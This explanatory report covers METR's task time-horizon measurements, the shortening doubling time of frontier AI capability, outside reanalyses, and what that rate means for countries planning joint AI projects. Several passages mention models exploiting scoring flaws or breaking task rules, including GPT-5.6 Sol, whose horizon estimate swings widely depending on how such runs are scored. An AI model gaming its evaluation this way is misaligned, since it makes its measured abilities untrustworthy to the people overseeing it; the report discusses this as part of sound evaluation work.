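# How fast frontier AI capability doubles, and what that means for countries trying to catch up

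## What a capability doubling time is, and where the hundred-day figure comes from

A capability doubling time is how long it takes for some measured ability of artificial intelligence (AI) systems to double. The best-known figures describe software work. Researchers time skilled people on a set of programming tasks, give the same tasks to AI models, and track the length, in human working time, of the tasks that the best models can complete. From 2019 to 2025, that length doubled about every seven months. Estimates made in 2026 from newer models alone are mostly between three and four months, and people often round them to a hundred days. The figure matters for national strategy because a country trying to build a leading AI model has to catch up with models that are improving at roughly this rate.

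### Terms and formula

The *frontier* is the set of the most capable AI systems at a given date, whether or not the public can use them. Most published measurements cover only publicly available systems. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, produces the most widely cited measurements and updates them on a web page. That page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, warns readers not to treat its list as a complete record of the strongest models. METR adds a model only once it is public, and it skips some releases for lack of staff time.

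Companies run stronger models internally than the ones they release. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes that including Anthropic's recent internal models raises the estimated speed-up in progress from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times the earlier rate. He thinks the internal models also rule out the argument, still possible from the public models alone, that progress jumped once and otherwise kept its old pace.

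The *doubling time*, T, is the number of days in which a measured quantity grows to twice its size. If T stays constant, the quantity grows over t days by a factor of

2^(t/T)

Suppose the best model can complete one-hour tasks today and T is 100 days. It will manage two-hour tasks after 100 days, four-hour tasks after 200 and eight-hour tasks after 300. Setting t to 365 turns any doubling time into a yearly growth factor:

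| Doubling time | Doublings in a year | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 1.9 | 3.6-fold |
| 131 days | 2.8 | 7-fold |
| 110 days | 3.3 | 10-fold |
| 100 days | 3.65 | 12.5-fold |
| 89 days | 4.1 | 17-fold |

Because T is in the exponent, small changes in it have large effects. A doubling time of 89 days instead of 100 gives over a third more growth in one year and nearly twice as much in two.

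The formula can also be used to find the doubling time from measured growth. If a quantity has grown by a factor of r in t days, then T = t / log₂(r). Akimov, in *AGI Progress Journal*, a personal newsletter, applied this to two successive record holders, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, at 394 minutes, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released 56 days later, at 870 minutes. The ratio is 2.2, or 1.14 doublings, so T is 49 days.

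A doubling time calculated from only two models is unreliable, though. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 as 12 hours, twice the value for GPT-5.2, which would make the doubling time 56 days. But METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 hours to 66. At the bottom of that range, Opus 4.6 would be slightly worse than GPT-5.2, and at the top, the doubling time would be about 16 days. Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 could be real or a statistical artefact. METR fits a line through many models to get its own doubling times, which reduces this noise but doesn't remove it.

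If every measured task length is too high by the same factor, the ratios between models don't change, and neither does the doubling time, T. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data with more uncertainty about how long people take. He found that a systematic error in the human times could move the models' scores by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The rate of growth is therefore more reliable than the level, unless the error grows with task length. ErnestScribbler names one possible error of this kind that he could not test, which is that METR may have had stronger people attempt the harder tasks.

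Two further terms describe the distance between developers. *Lag* is how many days or months after the leader a follower reaches the same measured level. *Capability ratio* is the leader's level divided by the follower's on the same day. If both double every T days and the follower is d days behind, the ratio is 2^(d/T). For a follower 200 days behind, the ratio is 4 when the doubling time is 100 days, about 2 when it is 196 days, and about 4.75 when it is 89 days.

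If the doubling time shortens, the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's grows even if the follower's lag in time stays the same. The absolute gap grows even when both the lag and the ratio stay constant. If the leader's models can complete four-hour tasks and the follower's can complete one-hour tasks, the gap is three hours. After a year with a doubling time of 100 days, the leader's models would complete tasks of about 50 hours and the follower's about 12.5 hours, a gap of about 38 hours.

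### From seven months to a hundred days

METR's measure, the *time horizon*, is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the working time a skilled human needs. When METR introduced this measure in March 2025, the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), a January revision with more and longer tasks, gives several doubling times based on overlapping data. The doubling time is 196 days for the whole series since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023 (with a confidence interval of 107 to 161), and 89 days for models since 2024. The 89-day figure is the most widely repeated but the least secure of the three, because METR published no interval with it and it covers the shortest period. It also depends on the choice of tasks. For the period since 2024, METR's older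 set of 170 tasks gave 109 days, while the new set of 228 gave 89. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty and therefore reflect a slightly different trend. A hundred days is almost exactly midway between the two results.

A second figure, about 3.5 months, comes from early 2026 commentary on these data. AI Productivity's *AI Forecaster Ajeya Cotra Says Agent Capabilities Are Doubling Every 3.5 Months* credits it to Ajeya Cotra, an AI safety researcher who had recently joined METR, and contrasts it with 212 days for 2019 to 2025. Cotra is more cautious in the main text of her own Planned Obsolescence post, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, where she writes that horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year through 2025, with "ambiguity" about whether the recent pace was faster.

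Her forecast shows how much that ambiguity mattered. In January the longest measured horizon was about five hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026, and she raised her median guess to 24 to allow for a faster pace. Within weeks METR had put Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and she abandoned the forecast as much too low. She now guessed that the longest horizon would exceed 100 hours at the end of the year, if METR could still measure it.

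By April, a New York Times article republished by The Indian Express had reported that the doubling time had fallen from seven months to "three to four months". The hundred-day figure appears in Akimov's newsletter, as "~100 days" for the whole period since 2024. Akimov calculated it using a value of 870 minutes (14.5 hours) for Opus 4.6, higher than the 12 hours in Lee's article. But Akimov preferred a different model, in which the doubling time had already fallen to about 77 days and was still shrinking.

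The most recent estimate dates from 20 November 2026, when METR published Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The doubling time reported from that update is 3.6 months, or about 110 days. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR had added more open-ended work and tasks that take people far longer than the earlier ones, and still found exponential growth on some capabilities. The article also says METR's original chart showed a doubling every four months, but the original figure was seven months. Such errors make the estimate's history hard to follow.

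None of these sources credits the round figure to a particular person. It is best understood as shorthand for several estimates of how quickly the length of tasks that AI models complete, mostly in software, is doubling, all based on METR's measurements. The rounding hides a fair amount of variation, since task length grows 17-fold in a year if it doubles every 89 days, but only 8-fold if it doubles every four months.

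### What a doubling does not mean

News reports tend to give the doubling time without saying what doubles. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026), for example, says AI is "getting twice as good" roughly every seven months. METR's data do not support that. METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so a model with a two-hour horizon cannot necessarily do every intellectual task that takes a person two hours. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but with very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

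The horizon measures how hard tasks are by how long they take people, not how long an AI system can work unattended. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

If Cotra is even partly right, successive doublings of the horizon are not equal increases in intelligence either. She points out that several people can't usefully split a typical one-hour job, such as fixing one failing test, because each action depends on the one before. A month-long job divides fairly well, and a project of several person-years is nearly always made up of smaller pieces. Going from one month to two may therefore take less new ability than going from one hour to two. In the extreme version of this view, a model that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size by dividing them up. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because people on a large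 project benefit from a sense of the whole that written plans don't capture.

A model is expected to fail half the time on tasks at its 50% horizon, and doubling the horizon cannot double that success rate, since the model would then never fail. The 50% figure is also an average, and results vary considerably between tasks of similar length. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

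The link between time horizon and economic value is even looser. METR's tasks are self-contained and a program can score them, whereas most jobs involve other people, background knowledge and results that no program can check. METR compares its human times to those of a new hire or freelancer who has never seen the project, so an eight-hour horizon is not equivalent to an experienced employee's working day. In a randomised trial METR ran in 2025, software developers believed AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but they were 19% slower. A follow-up in early 2026 estimated a speed-up of about 20%. Nobody could have predicted either result from the horizon chart.

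A doubling time also requires a scale with a true zero, because "twice as much" has no meaning without one. Task length has a true zero, so two hours is twice as long as one hour, whatever the unit. Temperature in Celsius does not, so 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research institute Epoch AI fits from results on many tests, is more like Celsius. One can ask how many points it rises in a year, but not how long it takes to double. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), cites a rule of thumb that links the two kinds of scale. Among the models that METR tested, each doubling of the horizon at 80% success went with a rise of about five ECI points.

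METR's November update contains an even clearer example of progress without a doubling time. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and had its researchers grade the designs. Newsroom America reports that the staff judged none of the designs useful, but that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year before. These grades can be ranked, but they have no zero or unit, so no doubling time can be calculated from them.

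### The inference for latecomers

The argument against joint national projects starts from the hundred-day figure. Countries that want to build a frontier model together need years to agree on terms, raise the money and assemble the computing power. If the length of tasks that frontier models can complete doubles every hundred days, it doubles about eleven times in three years, so a project that takes that long arrives too late to compete.

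This reasoning depends on several premises that can fail separately. Task length on software tests has to be a fair proxy for the abilities that countries care about, and its doubling time has to stay the same for as long as the project takes to set up. Setting up the project has to take years. The newcomer must be unable to catch up faster by using methods and models that others have already developed, because otherwise some of the doublings it missed while preparing would not count against it. Finally, even a steady lag must be enough of a disadvantage that arriving second is hardly worth the money.

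## Timed tasks: how METR measures the length of work AI can do

The argument against late joint projects relies on the time horizon being a fair proxy for ability and on its doubling time being settled. Both assumptions depend on how the horizon is measured. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They timed skilled people on a set of tasks, ran each AI model on every task several times, and fitted a curve relating a model's chance of success to the time a person needs. A model's time horizon is the task length at which its curve crosses 50%. Fitting a straight line to the best models' horizons, on a logarithmic scale, then gives the doubling time.

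### Choosing tasks and timing people

The original suite had 170 tasks, all of which a computer program can score. Sixty-six are single steps that take a software developer between one and 30 seconds, such as picking the shell script out of a list of four file names. Kwa and colleagues wrote these to measure models from before 2023, whose horizons were seconds long. Another 97 tasks, mostly from a collection called HCAST, take between one minute and 30 hours. The remaining seven come from RE-Bench, a set of eight-hour problems in machine-learning engineering.

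Looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia takes about a minute. Finding and fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes. Writing a script to convert data from one format to another, using only examples to work out the rules, takes 56 minutes. One eight-hour task is to write custom code for graphics processors so that a program for testing trading strategies runs 30 times faster. Kwa and colleagues think tasks start to resemble small paid projects at around one hour.

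METR counts a task as long only if it can't be split into short, independent ones. It would treat a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task repeated a thousand times, since a thousand people could do one each. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each fix exposes a new problem that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand.

To measure how long the tasks take people, Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. The people were professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which keeps one slow person from dominating the result. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half.

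Failed human attempts don't count towards a task's length. On the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, people succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts. Another 21 tasks had no human timings, so the researchers estimated their lengths. Outside analysts, including ErnestScribbler, have questioned both practices.

The choice of people matters even more than the averaging. In a small side experiment, Kwa and colleagues gave contractors real issues from METR's own software projects, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. The models performed as the contractors' times would predict, and worse than the maintainers' times would predict. If that ratio held generally, a two-hour horizon would correspond to between 7 and 24 minutes of work for someone who already knew the code.

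### From repeated runs to a time horizon

To do these tasks, a language model needs a scaffold, software that gives it tools, passes it the results of its actions and lets it continue. The horizon therefore measures the model and scaffold together. METR first tries out scaffolds on a small practice set, then runs the model six times on each task in the main set (eight times in the 2025 study). Each run has limits on time and on the amount of text the model can process. Reviewers then look for runs in which the model exploited a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the work. The process takes at least one to two weeks per model.

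Kwa and colleagues scored every run as a success or a failure. When a task had a continuous score, such as how much faster a program became, they set a threshold based on human performance. For the RE-Bench tasks, the threshold was the average score that people reached in seven to nine hours. They also gave less weight to each task in a large family of similar tasks, so nine variants of one problem counted as three tasks.

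The next step is to fit a logistic curve to the successes and failures. In a form that uses base-2 logarithms, the curve is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here p is the probability of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and b sets how steeply p falls as tasks get longer. The fit finds the h and b that best match the model's results. When t equals h, the two logarithms cancel and p is one half, which is why h is the 50% horizon. Because the formula uses logarithms, h and t affect p only through their ratio.

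Suppose a model has h = 60 minutes and b = 0.6. A 15-minute task is two halvings below the horizon, so the exponent is −0.6 × 2 = −1.2, and p = 1 / (1 + 0.30), or about 77%. A four-hour task is two doublings above the horizon, and there the model succeeds about 23% of the time. The same curve gives the horizon at any other success rate. Setting p to 0.8 and solving for t gives

t = h × 2^(−1.39/b)

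With these numbers t is about 12 minutes, so the model's 80% horizon is a fifth of its one-hour 50% horizon. If b were the same for every model, that ratio would never change, and the two horizons would double at the same rate.

The method borrows from item response theory, the statistics behind many school and aptitude tests. Such tests usually infer how hard each question is from who gets it right. Kwa and colleagues instead set each task's difficulty in advance as the time it takes a human, which lets them report a model's ability in minutes. This assumes that human time is a good guide to how hard a task is for models. On average it is a fairly good one, since the logarithm of human time accounts for about 80% of the variation in success rates in their data. But the relationship jumps at one minute, where the tiny tasks end and HCAST begins, and *On the estimation and validity of AI time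 horizons* (2026), a statistical critique, reports a kink between 2 and 30 minutes.

### From horizons to a doubling time

To get a doubling time, Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each frontier model's horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line by least squares. The slope is the number of doublings per day, so one divided by the slope is the doubling time in days. The models range from GPT-2, released in February 2019 with a horizon of two seconds, to OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025 with a horizon of 110 minutes. Those two horizons are 11.7 doublings apart, or about 193 days per doubling. The line through all the frontier models gave a longer doubling time of 207 days, partly because o3 sat well above the line. Kwa and colleagues took this as a sign that progress might have sped up since 2024.

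The confidence interval around the 207-day doubling time runs from 166 to 240 days. Kwa and colleagues calculated it by bootstrapping, which estimates how much a result depends on the particular sample. They drew 10,000 random samples, with repeats, from their task families, then from the tasks in each family, then from the runs of each task, and refitted everything each time. An unusually easy sample of tasks raises every model's horizon together, so it barely changes the doubling time.

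Fitting a straight line on a logarithmic scale assumes exponential growth. METR also tried a linear trend and a hyperbolic one, in which doubling times keep shrinking, and found that the exponential fitted the data to March 2025 much better than either. In reanalyses, outside researchers have disputed how firmly newer data support an exponential trend.

### Three editions of the measurement

METR has published three editions of the measurement: the original study, Time Horizon 1.1 in January 2026, and an update by Kinniment and colleagues on 20 November 2026. The doubling times in each edition depend heavily on which models are used to fit the trend line.

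| Edition | Models in the fit | Doubling time | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original study | 2019 to early 2025 | 207 days | 166–240 |
| Original study | 2024 only | 143 days | – |
| Original tasks, with models to November 2025 | since 2019 | 196 days | 162–223 |
| Original tasks, with models to November 2025 | since 2023 | 165 days | 129–211 |
| Original tasks, with models to November 2025 | since 2024 | 109 days | – |
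| Time Horizon 1.1 | since 2019 | 196 days | – |
| Time Horizon 1.1 | since 2023 | 131 days | 107–161 |
| Time Horizon 1.1 | since 2024 | 89 days | – |
| November 2026 update | including 2026 models | about 110 days (3.6 months) | – |

A dash marks a figure given without an interval. In each of the first two editions, leaving out older models shortens the doubling time considerably, and in Time Horizon 1.1 it falls by more than half.

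Changing the tasks also changes the measured doubling time, even when the models stay the same. For version 1.1, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, mostly because descriptions were confusing, scoring had errors or models could cheat too easily. It then retested 14 models. The measured horizon of the November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214. The two models came out about 640 days apart, so the horizon doubled every 159 days between them on the old figures and every 109 days on the new ones.

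METR also changed the software it uses to run the tests, but this accounts for little of the difference. On the new tasks, o3's horizon was 116 minutes with the old software and 119 with the new.

Both editions give a doubling time of 196 days for the whole series partly because they share data. METR did not rerun GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, which would have needed major changes to the scaffold, so the new long-run line starts from the old edition's values. Shared tasks also make the intervals for models since 2023 less useful for comparing the editions. Those intervals describe how much the estimate would vary with an entirely new set of tasks, but most of the tasks in the two editions are the same.

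Kwa and colleagues had already measured horizons on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming benchmark, in 2025. The horizon there doubled about every 70 days, roughly twice as fast as on their own tasks over a similar period. They suspected that the difference came from the benchmark's human times, which are estimates for engineers who have spent a few hours getting to know the code. These estimates may understate how long the easier tasks take an outsider, which would make early models' horizons too short and the growth from early to later models look too fast.

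In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that stops a fitted curve from following random noise too closely. The correction lowered the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from 14.5 hours to about 12, which is why both values are in circulation. It also raised the model's 80% horizon from 63 minutes to 70, because the corrected curve is steeper. The first change is about a quarter of a doubling, so it should lengthen the January doubling times only slightly.

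The November update's doubling time of 3.6 months (about 110 days) is longer than the 89 days in version 1.1, but this is weak evidence of a slowdown because METR had changed the tasks again. The previous change of tasks had moved the figure for models since 2024 by 20 days, and 110 days is within version 1.1's interval for models since 2023. The newer editions are consistent with a doubling time of about three months to a little over four.

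The doubling time affects how soon AI reaches a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. In 2025 Kwa and colleagues extrapolated their trend and got a date between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Starting from Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February 2026, a doubling time of 196 days gives early 2028, and one of 110 days gives spring 2027. By then, a group of countries that began negotiating in late 2026 might still be choosing a site.

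### The measurement ceiling

METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks it can do to place the model on the scale. By early 2026 it was running out of tasks that models failed. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that the original tasks mostly took people eight hours or less, so keeping up with newer models would require much longer ones. Version 1.1 had already raised the number of tasks of at least eight hours from 14 to 31, which helped lower the top of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times.

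Three months after Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 had nearly used up the extra room. Ajeya Cotra, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, counted 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours in the data, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. With so few clear failures, METR could not precisely estimate the upper end of the curve, so the model's confidence interval was very wide. The top of the interval is 12 times the bottom, a gap equal to about a year of progress if the doubling time is a hundred days.

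When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR excludes models above that limit from its trend. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software that extends METR's trend into the future, follows the same rule and leaves out every model whose 50% horizon exceeds 16 hours. Until the November update, the published trend therefore didn't include the strongest models of mid-2026, and readers had to estimate their horizons by extending the line from the models just below them.

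OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR evaluated in June, had the widest spread. METR estimated its horizon at either 11 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how it scored runs in which the model broke the rules. The larger figure is at least 24 times the smaller, a difference of more than four and a half doublings. At a hundred days per doubling, that is equivalent to about 15 months of progress. A large spread is expected near the ceiling, because rescoring a few runs can remove most of the remaining failures and leave few to limit the estimate.

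Longer tasks are the obvious remedy, but their human times are less reliable. In version 1.1, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and the other 26 lengths are estimates. Timing three attempts at each of ten 40-hour tasks would take 1,200 hours, nearly half the human time in the whole original study. About half the attempts at the collections of longer tasks in that study failed. METR's January data can't rule out that the estimates for the longest tasks are consistently too high, which would make recent models look better than they are and the doubling time look shorter.

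### Is 50% success too low a bar?

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected to the reaction to METR's Mythos result. The forecaster Peter Wildeford had worried that Mythos had broken the graph. Marcus replied that the tasks had run out only at the arbitrary level of 50% success, and that there was plenty of room left at 80% and more at 95%. He sees reliability as the main weakness of generative AI and thinks a chart based on 50% success doesn't address it at all.

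The 80% results support him on the level of performance. For Claude Opus 4.5, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported METR's first estimates as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%. The 50% horizon was a record, but the 80% horizon was about the same as that of older models. OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released earlier the same month, had an 80% horizon of 32 minutes. Opus 4.6 has an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, a tenth of its 50% horizon. By Cotra's count, it reliably solved only four of the 19 long tasks.

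The gap is even wider at the success rates Marcus would prefer. Extending the curve that passes through Opus 4.6's two horizons gives a 95% horizon of about five minutes. That figure is not very reliable, because it assumes the curve stays logistic far from its middle. METR gives a related reason for not publishing a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, and very short ones, and the result would be very sensitive to broken tasks. If one task in a hundred has a faulty scoring program, a perfect model would still score only 99%.

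Marcus's objection is weaker against the doubling time. Kwa and colleagues found that from 2019 to 2025 the 80% horizon doubled every 204 days and the 50% horizon every 207 days. The 80% horizons were four to six times shorter throughout, but a country trying to catch up would have faced much the same rate of change at either success rate.

Reliability in newer models, however, seems to be improving somewhat more slowly than the headline 50% horizon, as Marcus would predict. GPT-4's 80% horizon in March 2023 was about 37 seconds, roughly a sixth of its 50% horizon. Opus 4.6's was 70 minutes, a tenth of its 50% horizon. Between those two models, the 80% horizon doubled about every 155 days and the 50% horizon about every 140. Two models are too few to establish a trend, and Opus 4.6's 50% horizon is very uncertain. Even so, the 80% horizon grew more than a hundredfold between the two models.

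Marcus also suspects that much of the recent advance comes from tools around the model, such as code interpreters and checking programs, rather than from larger models. The chart can't show whether he is right, because METR tests each model together with its scaffold.

### Messy work and judgment

METR largely accepts Marcus's other complaint, that the chart covers only software. It is harder to say how much this narrow coverage matters, because even within software, plenty of work has no clear test of success.

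Kwa and colleagues rated the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 features that make real work messy, such as limited resources, novelty and a changing environment. Models did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length. But they improved at a similar rate on the messier and cleaner halves of the tasks, with no sign of a plateau on the messier half. This is decent evidence that a moderate amount of mess lowers the horizon without changing the doubling time. It is weak evidence about very messy work, because every task in the sample was still tidy enough for a program to score.

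The researchers also read failed runs to see what had changed. Of 31 failures by a late-2023 version of GPT-4, 12 came from repeating an action that had already failed, compared with only two of 32 failures by o1, OpenAI's reasoning model of late 2024. Half of o1's failures came from giving up too early, though o1 was failing on harder tasks. Models still struggled when they got no clear feedback or had to seek out information that nobody had pointed them to.

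Later work by METR found that AI systems scored substantially lower when people judged their work as a whole than when a program graded it. Code can pass every automatic test and still not be good enough for a maintainer to accept.

The November update also included tasks that depend on judgment. METR chose them for their relevance to automating AI research, which its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) had also examined. In one task, the evaluation-design test, METR's staff found none of the designs useful but graded the newest models as borderline, Newsroom America reported. Both findings can be true only if a design can barely meet METR's standard and still not be one its staff would use.

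In the other test, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Designing an evaluation requires judging what is worth measuring, and grading an argument requires judging which considerations matter. Researchers need both kinds of judgment when they decide what to work on next, and a program can't check either kind in seconds.

Training methods may explain the weakness. Developers have made large gains in coding and mathematics through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. This works well when a program can check each attempt quickly. It is much harder to apply to choosing a research direction, because it may take months to find out whether the choice was good, and people may disagree even then. If this explanation is right, the hundred-day figure comes from the kind of work where progress should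 be fastest. Consistent with this, OpenAI reported in the same week that its models did less well on real tasks from its employees than on METR's original suite.

Two tests are a narrow sample of judgment, so they are weak evidence of how fast it is improving. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the move towards more creative evaluations and was not surprised that models fell short on them, but said a fuller understanding would take much more work. Matt Putz, who contributed to the update, expects trends to remain difficult to establish on tasks that are hard to verify.

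## Reanalyses of the same data: is the growth exponential, and is the rate fixed?

METR publishes the results of its test runs, so outside researchers can fit their own curves to them. These researchers reach quite different conclusions, partly because they ask different questions. Some ask whether the time horizon has grown exponentially or along some other rising curve. Others accept that it has grown exponentially and ask whether the rate is fixed, since growth can follow one exponential for years and then switch to a faster one. A separate dispute is whether the time a person needs for a task, which the vertical axis of METR's chart is based on, is a good measure of how hard the task is for an AI model.

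### How much the choice of models matters

The data determine the doubling time only loosely, as estimates from different pairs of models show. In METR's January 2026 table, GPT-4 (released 14 March 2023) has a horizon of 3.5 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5 (released 24 November 2025) has one of 320 minutes. That is 6.5 doublings in 986 days, or one every 151 days. Starting instead from Claude 3.7 Sonnet (released 24 February 2025), which has a horizon of 60 minutes, gives 2.4 doublings in 273 days, or one every 113 days.

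METR's interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes. Moving the model to either end of that interval changes the doubling times as follows:

| Starting model | Opus 4.5 at 170 minutes | At 320 minutes | At 729 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 176 days | 151 days | 128 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 182 days | 113 days | 76 days |

The interval for Opus 4.5's time horizon is about two doublings wide, whichever earlier model one starts from. That is a modest share of the 6.5 doublings in the longer window but most of the 2.4 in the shorter one, so the shorter window is compatible with almost any proposed rate. These ranges are probably too wide, because they vary Opus 4.5's horizon while holding the earlier model's fixed, whereas an unusually easy set of tasks would raise both. In the January note *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (METR, 2026), Thomas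 Kwa writes that the error in comparing two models is a bit smaller than the error in either one's horizon.

A longer window reduces the noise but averages out any real change of pace. Kwa says in the same note that horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months since the original study, a doubling every 3.5 months, but he still stands by the long-run rate of a doubling every six to seven months. Both rates can accurately describe the past, and anyone planning a project has to choose which one to extrapolate.

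The newest model has a large influence on a short trend, and its horizon is usually the least certain. Alexander Barry's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, March 2026) recalculates Claude Opus 4.6's horizon without the publicly available tasks, which make up about 15% of the suite. The horizon falls from just under 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the difference comes from removing RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning engineering problems on which Opus 4.6 did very well. Anthropic told METR it had not trained on the public tasks. Barry suspects the drop only reflects how much a handful of tasks can change the result.

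Errors in the human times also affect the horizon estimates. Barry estimated that 80% of individual timings are within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' guesses are within a factor of four. The most extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated, so METR's longest tasks are probably shorter than recorded. To gauge the effect, he added noise to the task lengths, tracked how the horizon changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This lowered Opus 4.6's horizon to 7 hours 38 minutes but made little difference to models before Opus 4.5. He warns against relying on the exact number, because the same amount of added noise sometimes left the horizon unchanged and sometimes more than doubled it.

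These corrections mostly affect the newest models, so they lengthen the recent doubling time. The next table shows the doubling time between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose time horizon is kept at 60 minutes for simplicity, and Opus 4.6, released 346 days later.

| Estimate for Opus 4.6 | Horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 11 h 59 min | 97 days |
| All tasks, adjusted for noise | 7 h 38 min | 118 days |
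| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | 122 days |
| Private tasks, adjusted for noise | 5 h 20 min | 143 days |

A line fitted through many models would move less than this. Still, the range matters: over a three-year project, the horizon grows about 2,500-fold if it doubles every 97 days and about 200-fold if it doubles every 143 days.

### A curve that had already turned

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, make the most direct case against exponential growth. The three researchers, at the University of Pennsylvania, took 15 frontier models from METR's older data, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. They fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that starts out like an exponential and later flattens towards a ceiling:

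h = γ × σ(δ₁d + δ₂), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here h is the horizon, d is the release date and γ is the ceiling. The other two parameters set the curve's steepness and the date of its turning point, when growth in minutes per day stops speeding up. METR tried a sigmoid in 2025 and put the turning point far in the future. In February 2026, Ge and colleagues put it at 6 June 2025.

A sigmoid is at half its ceiling at the turning point. On METR's older tasks, the best models of April to July 2025 had horizons of about 95 to 110 minutes, so the fitted ceiling should be roughly 210 minutes. Newer models soon passed it. Opus 4.5 came out five days after the last model in the fit and had a horizon of 289 minutes on the same older tasks. On the newer tasks, GPT-5.2 reached 394 minutes and Opus 4.6 about 12 hours. The intervals are wide, but three successive results above a real ceiling would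 be unlikely to occur by chance.

The sigmoid had looked much better than the exponential partly because of how Ge and colleagues scored them. They used mean squared error in minutes, which was 27 for the sigmoid and 340 for METR's exponential. Missing a 170-minute horizon by 20 minutes adds 400 to the total before averaging, while putting GPT-2's horizon at 20 seconds instead of two seconds adds only 0.09. METR fits its line to logarithms, where a tenfold error counts the same at any length, but Ge and colleagues chose their sigmoid to minimise the error in minutes, so it was bound to do well on that measure. They acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair, and that they scored every curve on the data used to fit it.

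METR distrusts sigmoids in general because small changes in the data can produce wildly different ceilings. Well before the turning point, σ(x) is almost equal to e^x, and the formula reduces to h ≈ γe^(δ₂) × e^(δ₁d). Doubling the ceiling γ and lowering δ₂ by the logarithm of two, which delays the turning point, leaves this early part of the curve unchanged. Data from that stretch therefore can't distinguish a ceiling of one day from a ceiling of a century. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, grants that no process can grow forever and cites epidemics as growth that flattens. But a government can't tell from this whether the curve will bend before its project is finished.

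Ge and colleagues also proposed a two-part curve, which is harder to dismiss:

h = γ₁ × b(d) × (1 + γ₂ × r(d))

The function b is the ability of the underlying language model, and r is the extra ability from training models to reason step by step, which is 0 for models without that training. If each part follows its own sigmoid, their product can look exponential as long as one technology takes over when another flattens. The paper proves this for a simplified case in which several sigmoids have evenly spaced turning points. Their product grows exponentially at first, then more slowly as each sigmoid levels off, and stops growing after the last one does.

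The fit to METR's data puts the inflection point for base ability at 21 November 2024, shortly after OpenAI released its first reasoning model, and projects the one for reasoning at 6 June 2026. The two-part curve stays close to METR's exponential until early July 2026 and then flattens. Reasoning (r) is at half its maximum at its inflection point, and the base would be close to flat by then, so the horizon could do little more than double after June.

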